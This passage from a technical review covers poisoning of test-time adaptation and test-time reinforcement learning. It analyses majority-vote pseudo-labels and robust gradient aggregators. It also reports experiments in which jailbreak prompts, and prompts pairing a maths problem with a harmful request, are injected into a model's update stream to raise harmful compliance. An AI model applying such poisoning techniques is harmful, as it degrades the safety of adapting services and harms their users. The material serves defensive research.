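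When the population majority is wrong, the same formula gives a lower bound on how often the voted label is wrong. At ρ = 0.4, the 64-vote label is wrong at least 72% of the time, and more rollouts raise that bound towards 100%.

Hostile votes below the flipping threshold also increase the number of rollouts needed to limit sampling error. If ρ = 0.6 and an attacker controls a random 10% of the votes, the correct answer's expected share falls to 54%, so γ falls from 0.1 to 0.04. By the bound, keeping the error below 5% then takes about 940 rollouts instead of 150.

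Averaged over many prompts, the rate of wrong labels approaches α, the share of prompts whose population majority is wrong. Hostile prompts can raise α. If 5% of the prompts are hostile and the model's most common response to each is the one the attacker wants, α can rise by almost 5 percentage points, and more rollouts will not lower it.

Wang and colleagues note that a wrong population majority is generally impossible to detect without outside supervision, because it can look just as decisive as a right one. In one of their runs, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, agreement among the rollouts rose until it was almost complete, while the pseudo-labels stayed almost entirely wrong and accuracy fell to zero.

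The 64 votes are independent only in the sense that, once the prompt and parameters are fixed, each rollout is a separate random draw. This is why the exponential bound holds. But all the draws come from one model and share its misconceptions. Asking the same person a question 64 times gives a precise estimate of what that person believes, but very little further evidence that the belief is true. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wu, Tan and colleagues) reports that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives systematic bias in the model as one reason.

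The update then reinforces whichever answer won the majority vote. He et al. show that fully optimising a fixed majority-vote reward would multiply the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/λ), whether that answer is right or wrong. Here λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters. A real gradient step produces only part of this increase, but repeated steps can add up.

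*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds evidence from outside the model by having a tool check the candidate answers, which can overturn a popular but false one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) still relies on the model's own votes but gives positive rewards only when agreement is strong. This reduces noise from split votes, but it cannot catch a wrong answer on which the votes strongly agree.

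### Harmful prompts in the stream

The most direct evidence on hostile prompts comes from Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They ran TTRL on AMC, a set of competition maths problems, after mixing in jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training. They added 60 jailbreak prompts for every 100 maths problems, so jailbreak prompts made up 37.5% of the stream.

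The experiments covered five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and three collections of jailbreak prompts. The third collection, Llama artifacts, was tuned against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the attack success rate before and after the updates. This rate is the share of held-out prompts from the same collection that drew a harmful response, as judged by a separate safety model. The last two columns give maths accuracy after TTRL on maths problems alone and the range of maths accuracy across the three injected runs.

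| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts | Maths, no injection | Maths, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 → 5% | 41 → 3% | 74 → 0% | 14.8% | 10.7–13.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 → 10% | 36 → 2% | 82 → 94% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% |
| Llama 1B | 9 → 2% | 6 → 1% | 18 → 0% | 10.8% | 1.2–6.1% |
| Llama 3B | 5 → 1% | 35 → 16% | 8 → 0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% |
| Llama 8B | 1 → 1% | 3 → 0% | 90 → 88% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% |

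In most cases the hostile prompts made the models refuse more often. Khattar and colleagues explain this as amplification, in which the vote rewards whatever the model already tends to do, so a model that mostly refuses or mostly complies learns to do so even more. The rise from 82% to 94% and the fall from 41% to 3% both fit this account.

The smallest Qwen model seems to be an exception. It complied with 74% of the Llama artifacts prompts at the start and none at the end. The vote-counting method may explain this. When a response had no numerical answer, the system used its last token (a word or part of a word) as the label. Refusals tend to end the same way, so most of their votes go to one label, while harmful responses end in many different ways and split their votes. A minority of refusals with the same ending can therefore outvote a majority of harmful responses. If this explanation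 is right, the updates amplify the most common label, which may not correspond to the most common behaviour.

In all 15 combinations, maths accuracy ended 1.5 to 14 points below that of the uninjected run. In eight of the nine Llama runs, it also ended below the model's accuracy before any updates. The logs show that this happened partly because the models began reusing stock phrases across unrelated problems, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama often gave 0 as the answer.

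Part of the loss may come from training on fewer maths examples. The injected runs lasted 350 steps instead of 250, to make up for the maths problems that the jailbreak prompts displaced. But with 37.5% of the stream taken up by other prompts, they still had about an eighth fewer maths examples than the uninjected run. This could account for some of the smaller losses but hardly for a drop from 14% to zero.

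Updates on maths problems alone left harmful compliance almost unchanged in most cases, but they cut the Llama 3B model's rate on WildJailbreak from 35% to 5%. With jailbreak prompts added to the stream, the rate fell only to 16%. This left the model less harmful than before the updates, but more harmful than after updates on maths alone.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because the starting rate for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on WildJailbreak is 20% in one of the paper's tables and 6% in another. The training ran without a penalty for drifting from the original parameters, so the results don't show how much such a penalty would help.

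Ordinary prompts caused harm more consistently than jailbreak prompts did. Adding 50 harmless instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, raised the attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k for all five models. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the rate rose from 4% to 20%, and maths accuracy after training was 16.9% instead of 31.5%. The proposed explanation is that the updates reward following instructions in general, including harmful ones. Even a perfect detector of hostile inputs would have let these prompts through.

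### Prompts that smuggle a harmful answer past the vote

Plain jailbreak prompts are an unreliable attack because they often make the model safer. Khattar and colleagues also built prompts that combine a harmful request with a maths problem and tell the model to answer both. The vote depends on the maths answer, so rollouts that comply with both parts and reach the most common number get the reward. A rollout that refuses outright produces no number and gets no reward. Because the advantage applies to the whole text, the update reinforces the harmful part along with the calculation.

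With these prompts, the attack success rate against the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose to 45% on JailbreakV-28k, a collection that had almost never worked against it, and the model's maths accuracy fell to 3.3%. Both Qwen models also became more harmful. The prompts even pass a filter that rewards only numeric answers.

The effect depended on the choice of harmful requests. When the researchers built the combined prompts for the Llama model from JailbreakV-28k instead of Llama artifacts, harmful compliance rose for about 100 steps and then returned to its starting level. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not become more harmful when its prompts came from Llama artifacts. Maths accuracy still stopped improving in both cases.

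All of the test-time prompts were these combined prompts, so ε was 100%. The experiment shows that the attack can work, but not how many combined prompts it takes when they are mixed with ordinary ones.

The paper varies the share of plain jailbreak prompts from 5% to 60%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and JailbreakV-28k, larger shares produced a larger fall in harmful compliance, but the trend did not hold consistently for other models and jailbreak collections. This series also used a different labeling rule, which gave every response without a number the same empty label. The results therefore do not establish a threshold below which an operator is safe, and they cover only a case in which the injection made the model less harmful.

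There may be no threshold below which hostile prompts have no effect. TTRL's majority vote acts something like a median within each prompt, but TTRL then averages the resulting gradients across the prompts in a batch. Here a batch held eight prompts, so a single hostile one supplied an eighth of the average. If the gradients from hostile prompts point in a consistent direction, their effect on each step should grow roughly in proportion to the prompts' share of the batch, starting from zero. Nobody seems to have measured this directly for harmful compliance.

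### Giving uncertain votes less influence

Wang and colleagues propose a more cautious update, PC-Dr.DPO. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Here the preferred response is a rollout with the winning answer, and the other is a rollout with a different answer. For each pair i, let ν_i be the current model's estimated probability that the preferred response is better, relative to a reference model. The loss for a prompt x with N pairs is

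L(x) = −β_x log[(1/N) Σ ν_i^(1/β_x)], with β_x = β_base · κ(x),

where κ(x) is the share of rollouts that gave the most common answer and β_base is a constant, set to 2. Each pair receives a weight proportional to ν_i^(1/β_x). When the vote is split, κ and β_x are small, and the weight shifts towards pairs on which the model already agrees with the label. Those pairs have smaller gradients, so an uncertain prompt tends to change the model less.

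For example, if two pairs have ν = 0.6 and ν = 0.4, the first gets 55% of the weight at κ = 1 and 69% at κ = 0.25, but the paper's upper bound on the size of the update falls by only about 6%. The reference model is the model from the previous round, so in each round every ν is exactly 0.5 and all pairs have equal weight until the first gradient step.

The method matched or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Two of the 24 are ties in which every method collapsed. On AMC, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 45.8% with the full method and 42.0% with a constant β.

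The experiments did not include an attacker, and the design addresses only sampling error. A hostile prompt on which the model is confidently wrong has a high κ and keeps its influence. If all rollouts agree, the prompt yields no pairs, but the system stores the responses. If the same prompt appears again later and produces a different majority, the system trains the model back towards the stored responses. This helps the model retain good solutions, but it would also preserve a harmful consensus.

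PC-Dr.DPO also replaces the plain vote with a weighted one. Each rollout's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the latest model and its probability under the previous round's model, and the answer with the highest total weight wins. This raised accuracy on AMC from 44.6% to 45.8%. But the weights have no fixed limit, so one extreme rollout can outweigh many ordinary ones, which can't happen when every rollout counts equally.

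### Asking several judges

Many tasks have no short final answer to vote on, so some systems ask a language model to grade the responses, and the grader can be the same model that wrote them. In one study, He and colleagues trained small models to build arithmetic expressions that reach a target number, with rewards from the model's own check of its work. Reward accuracy dipped after about 200 steps, as the model began to produce answers that its check wrongly accepted, and then recovered. Although checking is far easier than solving in this task, one base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions.

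A panel of different models seems safer, and a median can combine their scores. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses five language models to rate the harmfulness of medical answers. If four give 0.1 and one gives 0.6, the mean is 0.2 and the median stays at 0.1. With two unreliable jurors, the median is guaranteed to fall within the range of the three reliable scores. The paper states that it equals the median of those three, which is not always true. If the reliable scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and the other two jurors both give 1, the median of all five is 0.5 instead of 0.2.

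For judges that rate several qualities at once, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score vectors, which has a breakdown point of 50%. They tested 13 open-weight models as judges and corrupted up to half of the scores. The geometric median did about 19% better than the mean when the corrupted scores looked plausible individually but not in combination. It did better by orders of magnitude when they fell far outside the permitted scale, though a simple range check would catch many of those. The mean did better when the errors were only random noise.

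These guarantees concern the share of judges that fail on a given response, and judges tend to fail together. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between the failures of different judges. If three judges each fail 10% of the time, two or more fail together in 2.8% of cases when their failures are independent, but in at least 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. An attacker can make this worse by searching for a response that misleads all of them. Drawing the panel from different model families probably helps, but the panel still gives less protection than the same number of independent judges would.

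### Fitting a reward to corrupted preferences

The methods so far combine votes or scores on one response at a time. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward learned from a whole dataset of preferences. Each record contains two sequences of actions and a label for the better one. The paper assumes strong contamination, in which the attacker sees all N records and may change any εN of them, including the labels.

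Their method replaces ordinary maximum likelihood, which fits the reward to all the data, with a trimmed version that looks for the reward that best explains some subset containing a share 1 − ε of the records. In practice, the algorithm alternates between fitting a reward to the current subset and selecting the records that this reward explains best. An attacker can alter the action sequences as well as the labels, so the algorithm first screens the data for extreme values. A separate corruption-robust algorithm then learns a policy from the estimated reward.

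How much performance drops for a given ε depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the situations a good policy would encounter. With uniform coverage, the loss grows almost in proportion to ε. Under a weaker condition, it can grow as fast as ε^(1/4). Another condition, which limits how poorly the data may cover the target policy, gives a rate of √ε. At ε = 1%, these factors are about 0.01, 0.32 and 0.1, before multiplying by constants that grow with task length and the number of features.

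The proofs assume that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, that uncorrupted preferences follow a logistic model of the true reward, and that the operator knows a limit on ε. A language model updating on its own votes meets none of these conditions exactly. The logistic assumption is the most troublesome because it implies that clean labels, though noisy, agree with the true reward on average.

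In TTRL, the labels on benign prompts can be systematically wrong even when ε is zero. Trimming removes the records that disagree most with the fitted reward, so if most labels on some kind of problem share the same mistake, trimming is most likely to remove the correct ones. It could still help against a small number of adversarial preferences in a dataset whose labels mostly come from people or reliable tools.

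## Combining gradients so that a minority cannot steer them

Each input, or each prompt together with its rollouts, produces one gradient g_i, a list of d numbers with one entry for every parameter that the update may change. The system averages the n gradients in a batch and moves the parameters θ a small step η against the average:

θ⁺ = θ − η · (1/n) Σ g_i

The mean of n gradients has a breakdown point of 1/n, because a single hostile gradient can be arbitrarily long. Most research on alternatives to the mean comes from distributed training, where machines called workers send gradients to a central server and some workers may be faulty or malicious. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) notes that the classical methods in that field cannot tolerate even one bad worker. The remedy is a different aggregator, the rule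 that combines the gradients into one.

### Clipping each input's gradient

The simplest defence still averages the gradients but first limits the length of each one. With a limit C, clipping replaces g by g · min(1, C/‖g‖), which shortens longer gradients to length C and leaves the rest unchanged. Let b be the average of the benign clipped gradients and h the average of the hostile ones. If a fraction ε of the gradients is hostile, the overall average is (1 − ε)b + εh, which differs from b by ε(h − b). Neither b nor h can be longer than C, so the shift is at most 2εC.

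The service has to clip each input's gradient separately. Training code often clips only the batch average, which limits the size of the step but not the attacker's share of it. If the attacker's gradient is a thousand times longer than the rest, the clipped average still points almost exactly in the attacker's chosen direction.

Clipping reduces the attacker's influence but does not remove it. Suppose one prompt in a batch of eight is hostile and every gradient has length 1 after clipping. Benign gradients from different prompts partly cancel, so the average of the seven benign ones might have length 0.2. The benign prompts then contribute 7/8 × 0.2 = 0.175 to the batch average, and the hostile prompt contributes 1/8 × 1 = 0.125, about 70% as much as the other seven combined.

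The bound holds for any ε, even above one half, so a clipped average can't go to infinity, but it can still point the wrong way. Lowering C doesn't necessarily help, because once C is below the length of most benign gradients, clipping shrinks them along with the adversarial ones.

### Five aggregators

The other common rules replace the average. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, and Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proposed centred clipping in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*.

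- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate j separately: v_j = median(g_1j, …, g_nj).
- The trimmed mean sorts the values in each coordinate, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2k. The operator chooses k to be at least εn.
- The geometric median, which RoPoLL applies to judges' scores, is the v that minimises Σ‖v − g_i‖.
- Krum returns one of the gradients it received. Each g_i gets a score, the sum of ‖g_i − g_j‖² over the n − f gradients nearest to it (itself included), where f is the assumed number of hostile gradients. The lowest score wins.
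- Centred clipping starts from a guess v, usually the result of the previous step, and clips each gradient's difference from it to a radius τ: v⁺ = v + (1/n) Σ (g_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖g_i − v‖).

| Rule | Hostile share it tolerates | Operations | What it needs from benign gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | under 50% | about n·d | In each coordinate, the median lies near the mean |
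| Trimmed mean | up to the share trimmed from each end, under 50% | about n·d | Little useful information in the extreme values |
| Geometric median | under 50% | about n·d per iteration | Most gradients surround one centre |
| Krum | under 50%, with f known | about n²·d | One tight cluster, well represented by a single member |
| Centred clipping | 10% in the proof, more in tests | about n·d per iteration | A starting guess near their mean and a suitable τ |

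Memory may matter more than the number of operations. Ordinary averaging and clipping, including a single iteration of centred clipping, can use a running total. A straightforward implementation of the median or Krum has to hold every gradient at once. For eight prompts and a model with 7 billion parameters, those gradients take up 112 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

The tolerated shares say only when a rule fails completely. A finer measure is the robustness coefficient κ, the smallest number that satisfies

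‖output − benign mean‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the benign gradients from their mean)

for every possible set of gradients. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, collect upper bounds on κ. At ε = 10%, their formulas give 0.84 for the trimmed mean, 5.1 for both medians and 6.75 for Krum. For centred clipping the bound grows with the size of the batch and reaches 34 with 180 benign gradients. No rule can guarantee less than ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125.

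As ε falls towards zero, so does the bound for the trimmed mean, but the bounds do not fall below 4 for the two medians and 6 for Krum. For Krum, this reflects a real limitation of the method rather than a weak proof. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) prove that with 20 hostile gradients out of 200, Krum's coefficient lies between 1.2 and 6.6. It stays this high because Krum returns a single gradient, which is about as far from the benign mean as any other single gradient. MultiKrum, which averages the gradients with the best scores, does better, with a coefficient between 0.5 and 2.6 if it keeps 180 of the 200.

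The guarantee for centred clipping is hard to use in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, after enough iterations, the squared error is at most 4,000 × ε × ρ², where ρ² is an upper bound on the expected squared distance between two benign gradients. At ε = 1%, this allows an error of more than six times ρ. The case for centred clipping rests more on their image experiments, where it gave the best accuracy in almost every test with 5 of 25 workers hostile, and the result hardly changed when τ ranged from 0.1 to 1,000.

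### Small shifts in a million coordinates

The total shift in the coordinate-wise median grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, d. At ε = 1%, each coordinate can move by 0.013 standard deviations, so the median can move by about 13 standard deviations over a million independent coordinates. The usual approximation, ε√d, gives 10.

The attacker's shift of 10 or 13 standard deviations lies entirely along one direction, which the attacker chose. The random noise in the average of 200 benign gradients has a greater total length, about 71, but it is spread over a million directions and amounts to less than 0.1 along any one direction fixed in advance.

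Other simple rules have the same problem. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) groups the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median as rules whose worst-case error grows with √d. Modern networks often have more than a billion parameters, which makes ε√d more than 300 at ε = 1%. Spectral filters, which find the direction in which the gradients vary most, can keep the error independent of d.

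In high dimensions, plain clipping does about as well as the median. A benign gradient with a million coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, has a length of about 1,000. If the service clips at that length and the benign gradients mostly cancel, 1% contamination shifts the average by about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Even if they don't cancel, the shift is at most 20.

The shift of the coordinate-wise median depends on how many parameters the update changes, which can be far fewer than the model contains. If Tent adjusts 50,000 scale-and-shift parameters, the shift at ε = 1% is about 3 standard deviations instead of 13. Restricting the update this way somewhat reduces the model's ability to adapt, but it limits the attacker at any ε.

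### Failures with no attacker present

Robust rules can also do harm when every input is benign. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of values are drawn, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many values are drawn. The median also differs from the mean when values are skewed. For one long-tailed distribution in the same paper, the mean is 1.5 and the median about 1.26, and a larger sample does not close the gap.

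They then showed the same failure in a real training run on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They unbalanced the data so that about half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and each further digit was half as common as the one before. Sixteen honest workers each computed a gradient from one image at a time. Gradients from images of the same digit resemble each other, so in most steps the two most common digits supplied most of the gradients. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, the combined share of those two digits in the data, because the model had not learned the other eight. The trimmed mean and centred clipping avoided this problem because they let unusual gradients keep some influence.

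Karimireddy and colleagues think median-like rules may be good enough for standard image tasks with large batches, where the noise in each gradient is close to normal. They advise caution with small batches, unbalanced data and language tasks. A test-time update on a language model often involves all three.

Taking the median can also fail with a majority-vote reward, because prompts on which all the model's answers agree have a gradient of zero. If five of the eight prompts in a batch are unanimous, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median are both zero, so the model learns nothing from the three prompts on which its answers differed.

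### Rare but legitimate requests

A mixed stream of prompts can resemble the unbalanced digits. Suppose 95% of the prompts are maths problems in English and 5% are requests in Welsh. In one coordinate, the maths gradients follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the Welsh gradients all equal 10. If every prompt counted equally, the update would be the mean, 0.50. The table shows how much of this update each rule keeps in a large batch.

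| Rule | Combined value | Share of the fair influence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 100% |
| Centred clipping, one step from 0 with τ = 3 | 0.15 | 30% |
| Trimmed mean, 5% from each end | 0.11 | 23% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.07 | 13% |

The table would be the same if the 5% had been hostile inputs with the same gradients. The rules use only the gradients, so they reduce the influence of a benign minority as much as that of an attacker with similar gradients. The model would adapt to the majority and barely at all to the Welsh speakers, who may well be the users it served worst to begin with.

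Rare requests could stand out even more in TTRL, because the model is likely to be less sure of its answers to unfamiliar prompts, and split votes produce the strongest gradients.

One possible solution is to sort prompts by type, combine the gradients robustly within each type, and add up the results, but this makes small groups easy for an attacker to take over. If benign Welsh requests are 5% of the traffic, an attacker who sends about as many hostile ones controls only about 5% of the whole stream but half of the Welsh group, the point at which even the median breaks down.

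### The error that benign diversity leaves behind

Differences among honest participants also limit how well any rule can work under attack. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) observes that the standard aggregators rely heavily on honest workers having similar data. Tupitsa and colleagues point out that no method can tolerate any hostile workers unless there is some limit on how much the honest ones differ from each other.

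The usual limit has two parts. If ∇f_i is the expected gradient of honest worker i and ∇f is the average over all h honest workers, then

(1/h) Σ ‖∇f_i − ∇f‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇f‖².

G measures disagreement that remains even when the average gradient is zero, and B measures disagreement that grows with the average. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, show that training with a rule of coefficient κ approaches a point where the squared length of ∇f is of the order of

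κG² / (1 − κB²),

and that further training does not guarantee anything smaller. Their lower bound matches the upper one, though it uses the worst rule with a given κ, so a particular rule may do better. The proof of Shi and colleagues explains where the error comes from. They construct two groups of honest workers with different goals, and a rule that returns the same result for both. The server takes the same steps in either case, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

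Diversity also lowers the hostile share that a system can tolerate. With the best possible coefficient, ε/(1 − 2ε), the formula becomes εG²/(1 − (2 + B²)ε), which *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) reports as the optimal order. This expression goes to infinity at ε = 1/(2 + B²), so the limit on the hostile share is 50% when B = 0, 25% when B² = 2, and 10% when B² = 8.

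In the earlier batch of eight prompts, the benign gradients had length 1 and their average had length 0.2, so their average squared distance from the mean was 0.96. With one hostile prompt, the best possible κ is 1/6. The aggregated gradient can therefore be off by √(0.96/6) = 0.4, twice the length of the benign average, so the guarantee does not ensure that the step helps benign users. The step may still help in practice, since this is a worst case, but the guarantee is weak for a small, varied batch.

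Two techniques make the gradients more alike before aggregation. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each gradient with the average of its closest neighbours, which brings the error bounds of the trimmed mean and geometric median to the optimal order. Bucketing averages the gradients within random groups. Buckets of four reduce the squared spread to a quarter, but one hostile gradient contaminates its whole bucket, so if 5% of the gradients are hostile, about 19% of the buckets are contaminated. At that rate, with the coefficients from Shi and colleagues, buckets of four lower the bound on the median's squared error by about 60% but raise the trimmed mean's by about 60%.

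*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar floor for a method that gives every step a fixed length. The floor is proportional to κ times the spread of the honest gradients, and it disappears only if all honest workers have the same expected gradient.

Robust rules lose some performance even without an attack. Ruan and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 17 honest workers whose data differed strongly, and all the robust rules ended noticeably behind plain averaging. When they gave the workers similar data but very small batches, momentum (an average of each worker's recent gradients) closed the gap. Momentum averages out random noise, but it cannot remove lasting differences between workers. With 4 of the 17 workers hostile, a gap remained under every attack they tried.

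### From fixed workers to changing users

The guarantees for a single step carry over to test-time updates because they concern one set of n gradients, regardless of who sent them. Defences that track a sender over time are much harder to transfer, because a training server can keep a record for each worker, while every input to a public service may come from a new user. Karimireddy and colleagues note that no algorithm is guaranteed to reach the optimum if the hostile workers can change from round to round, and they suggest registering participants.

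Most recent work still assumes a fixed set of workers. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), for example, tests a newer training algorithm with 5 of 25 workers hostile on image tasks and 2 of 9 on language tasks. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) lets the hostile set change every round, as long as more than half the devices are honest. But it uses gradient coding, in which several devices process overlapping data, and unrelated users' prompts don't overlap this way.

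Many rules also require ε in advance, which is harder to determine for a live service than for a training cluster. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) estimate the average while allowing for uncertainty about which participants are honest, so the operator need not supply the number of attackers. They report strong results on three image datasets, including when that number varies over time.

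A service with user accounts can recover some of the structure of distributed training by averaging the gradients within each account and then combining those averages robustly. In the earlier example, where one account sent all 20 hostile images, this would reduce ε from 10% to about 0.6%. An attacker could open more accounts, so the protection depends on how difficult or expensive that is.

An attacker has less control over the gradient at test time than in distributed training. A malicious worker can send any list of numbers as its gradient, but someone who submits a prompt has to accept the gradient that the service computes from it. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that arbitrary gradients harm a model's performance on new data more than corrupted training data does. But the difference may be small for a capable attacker, since Bareilles and colleagues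 cite work suggesting that data poisoning can imitate attacks on gradients.

Lee and colleagues also tested their spectral filter in ordinary centralised training, where the attacker could only supply data. With under 5% of the MNIST data poisoned, the filter cut the success rate of two targeted attacks from over 85% to below 5%. This setting is closer to a test-time update, although the training data had labels.

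Federated test-time adaptation, where a server combines the clients' updates, is the most natural place to try these rules. In *FedPoisonTTP*, five of ten clients were hostile, and half of the inputs in their batches were poisoned. With Tent and plain averaging, the benign clients' accuracy on CIFAR-100-C fell from 68.1% to 55.2%. It fell only from 68.6% to 67.2% when clients adapted without sharing updates, so most of the harm came through the averaging. The paper mentions Krum, the geometric median and centred clipping as defences but tests none of them. Their robustness guarantees would not have held with half the clients hostile.

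There appears to be no published test of any of the five aggregators on the gradients of a test-time adaptation method. The closest method is MedBN, which takes medians of activations and leaves the gradient step unchanged. The TTRL variants described earlier change how votes become rewards or how much weight each rollout gets, not how the system combines gradients from different prompts. Someone may have tried a robust aggregator with TTRL in less prominent work. Until such tests appear, clipping each prompt's gradient is probably the most sensible default for a mixed stream, since it takes little compute, clearly limits each prompt's influence on the update and does not discard rare requests altogether.

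## Filters that decide which inputs may teach the model

Clipping limits how far each input can move the model, but every hostile input still takes part in the update. A filter excludes or down-weights suspicious inputs before the update. The service can still answer an excluded input without learning from it. Some filters use the model's confidence, some check the content or format of an answer, and some detect groups of inputs that push the model in the same direction.

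### What a filter's mistakes cost

Every realistic filter drops some benign inputs and misses some hostile ones. If it drops a share b of the benign inputs and misses a share m of the hostile ones, the remaining contamination is

ε′ = εm / (εm + (1 − ε)(1 − b)).

Suppose ε = 5%, m = 20% and b = 10%. A batch of 200 then starts with 10 hostile and 190 benign inputs. The filter lets through 2 hostile and 171 benign ones, so the remaining contamination is 2/173, or about 1.2%. The table gives the remaining contamination for other error rates, also starting from 5%.

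| Hostile inputs missed (m) | No benign inputs dropped | 10% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 9.5% |

A filter lowers contamination only if hostile inputs get through at a lower rate (m) than benign ones (1 − b). If the attacker learns to get every hostile input through, each benign input the filter drops increases the hostile share.

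*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports a case in which filtering did not reduce contamination. The case involved ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples, 1% of which were poisoned to teach the model to refuse. The filter dropped the half of the data with the highest loss, meaning the examples that the model predicted worst. This removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as a random choice would have. By the formula, discarding half the training data moved contamination from 1% to 1.04%. The paper's explanation is that the model had already learned to refuse requests during its safety training, so further refusals did not produce high loss.

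The formula also treats all benign inputs as interchangeable, which they aren't. A filter with b = 5% might drop benign inputs at random, or it might drop every request in Welsh and no other benign inputs.

### Confidence and entropy thresholds

The most common filter in test-time adaptation computes the entropy of the model's class probabilities for each input and uses the input in the update only if the entropy is below a threshold. One published setting is 0.05 × log K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes the threshold is 0.115, so an input passes only if the model gives its top class at least about 98% of the probability.

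Entropy measures how undecided the model is, so the filter can reject correct predictions and accept wrong ones. The earlier prediction with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.80, so the filter would reject it even if the top class were correct. A picture of a cat that the model labels "dog" with 99% confidence would pass, since the prediction's entropy is about 0.06 if the remaining 1% goes to a single class.

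Inputs that pass the threshold have a weaker effect on the model. Under Tent with ten classes, if all classes but the top one are equally likely, the push on the top class is strongest when its probability is about two thirds. At 98%, the push is less than a fifth as strong. But benign inputs are weakened in the same way, so the threshold does not reduce the attacker's relative influence among the inputs that pass.

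The best evidence on these filters comes from Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*. They argue that earlier tests exaggerated the danger by assuming too strong an attacker. Their attacker knows the original model but not its current parameters, cannot see other people's inputs, and can attack only once the service has started adapting. The attack of Wu and colleagues assumes access to both the current parameters and other people's inputs.

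Under the new rules, that attack became much weaker. On ImageNet-C, it raised Tent's error rate on benign images from 63% to 67% with half of the stream hostile. In the original experiments, it had raised the error rate from 45% to 75% with only 10% of inputs hostile. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but the gap is so large that most of the original damage probably depended on the attacker seeing the benign images.

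Su and colleagues then designed two attacks for the restricted setting. One produces images the model is very unsure about, and the other produces images it classifies confidently but wrongly. The table gives error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C images for five adaptation methods when half of the stream is adversarial. A frozen model's error rate was 44%.

| Method | No attack | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
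|---|---|---|---|
| Tent (no filter) | 20% | 74% | 54% |
| EATA (entropy threshold) | 18% | 30% | 45% |
| SAR (entropy threshold, more cautious optimiser) | 19% | 25% | 27% |
| CoTTA (averaging, augmentation, restoration) | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| ROID (weighted inputs, mixing with the original model) | 16% | 17% | 19% |

Images the model was unsure about (high entropy) harmed Tent most, while those it got confidently wrong (low entropy) harmed EATA most, as one would expect from EATA's entropy threshold. SAR also has an entropy threshold, but on CIFAR-100-C its error rate rose from 32% to 56% under the high-entropy attack and only to 43% under the low-entropy one, so the threshold did not stop the high-entropy images there.

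Their conclusion that adaptation methods are more robust than people had believed seems right for CoTTA and ROID, whose error rates barely changed on CIFAR-10-C when half the stream was adversarial. For Tent it is right only on ImageNet-C, where the worst attack left an error rate of 78%, slightly below the frozen model's 82%. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent under attack did far worse than the frozen model.

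Hiding the live parameters gave little protection. The attacker could use the service's answers to keep a private copy of the model roughly up to date. The high-entropy attack drove Tent's error rate to 73.9% with this copy and 73.6% with the true parameters.

To find out which safeguards matter, Su and colleagues added them one at a time to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C.

| Safeguards | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack |
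|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 54% |
| Threshold | 36% | 46% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 20% | 24% |
| Threshold, augmentation and averaging | 20% | 20% |
| All of these and restoration | 20% | 20% |
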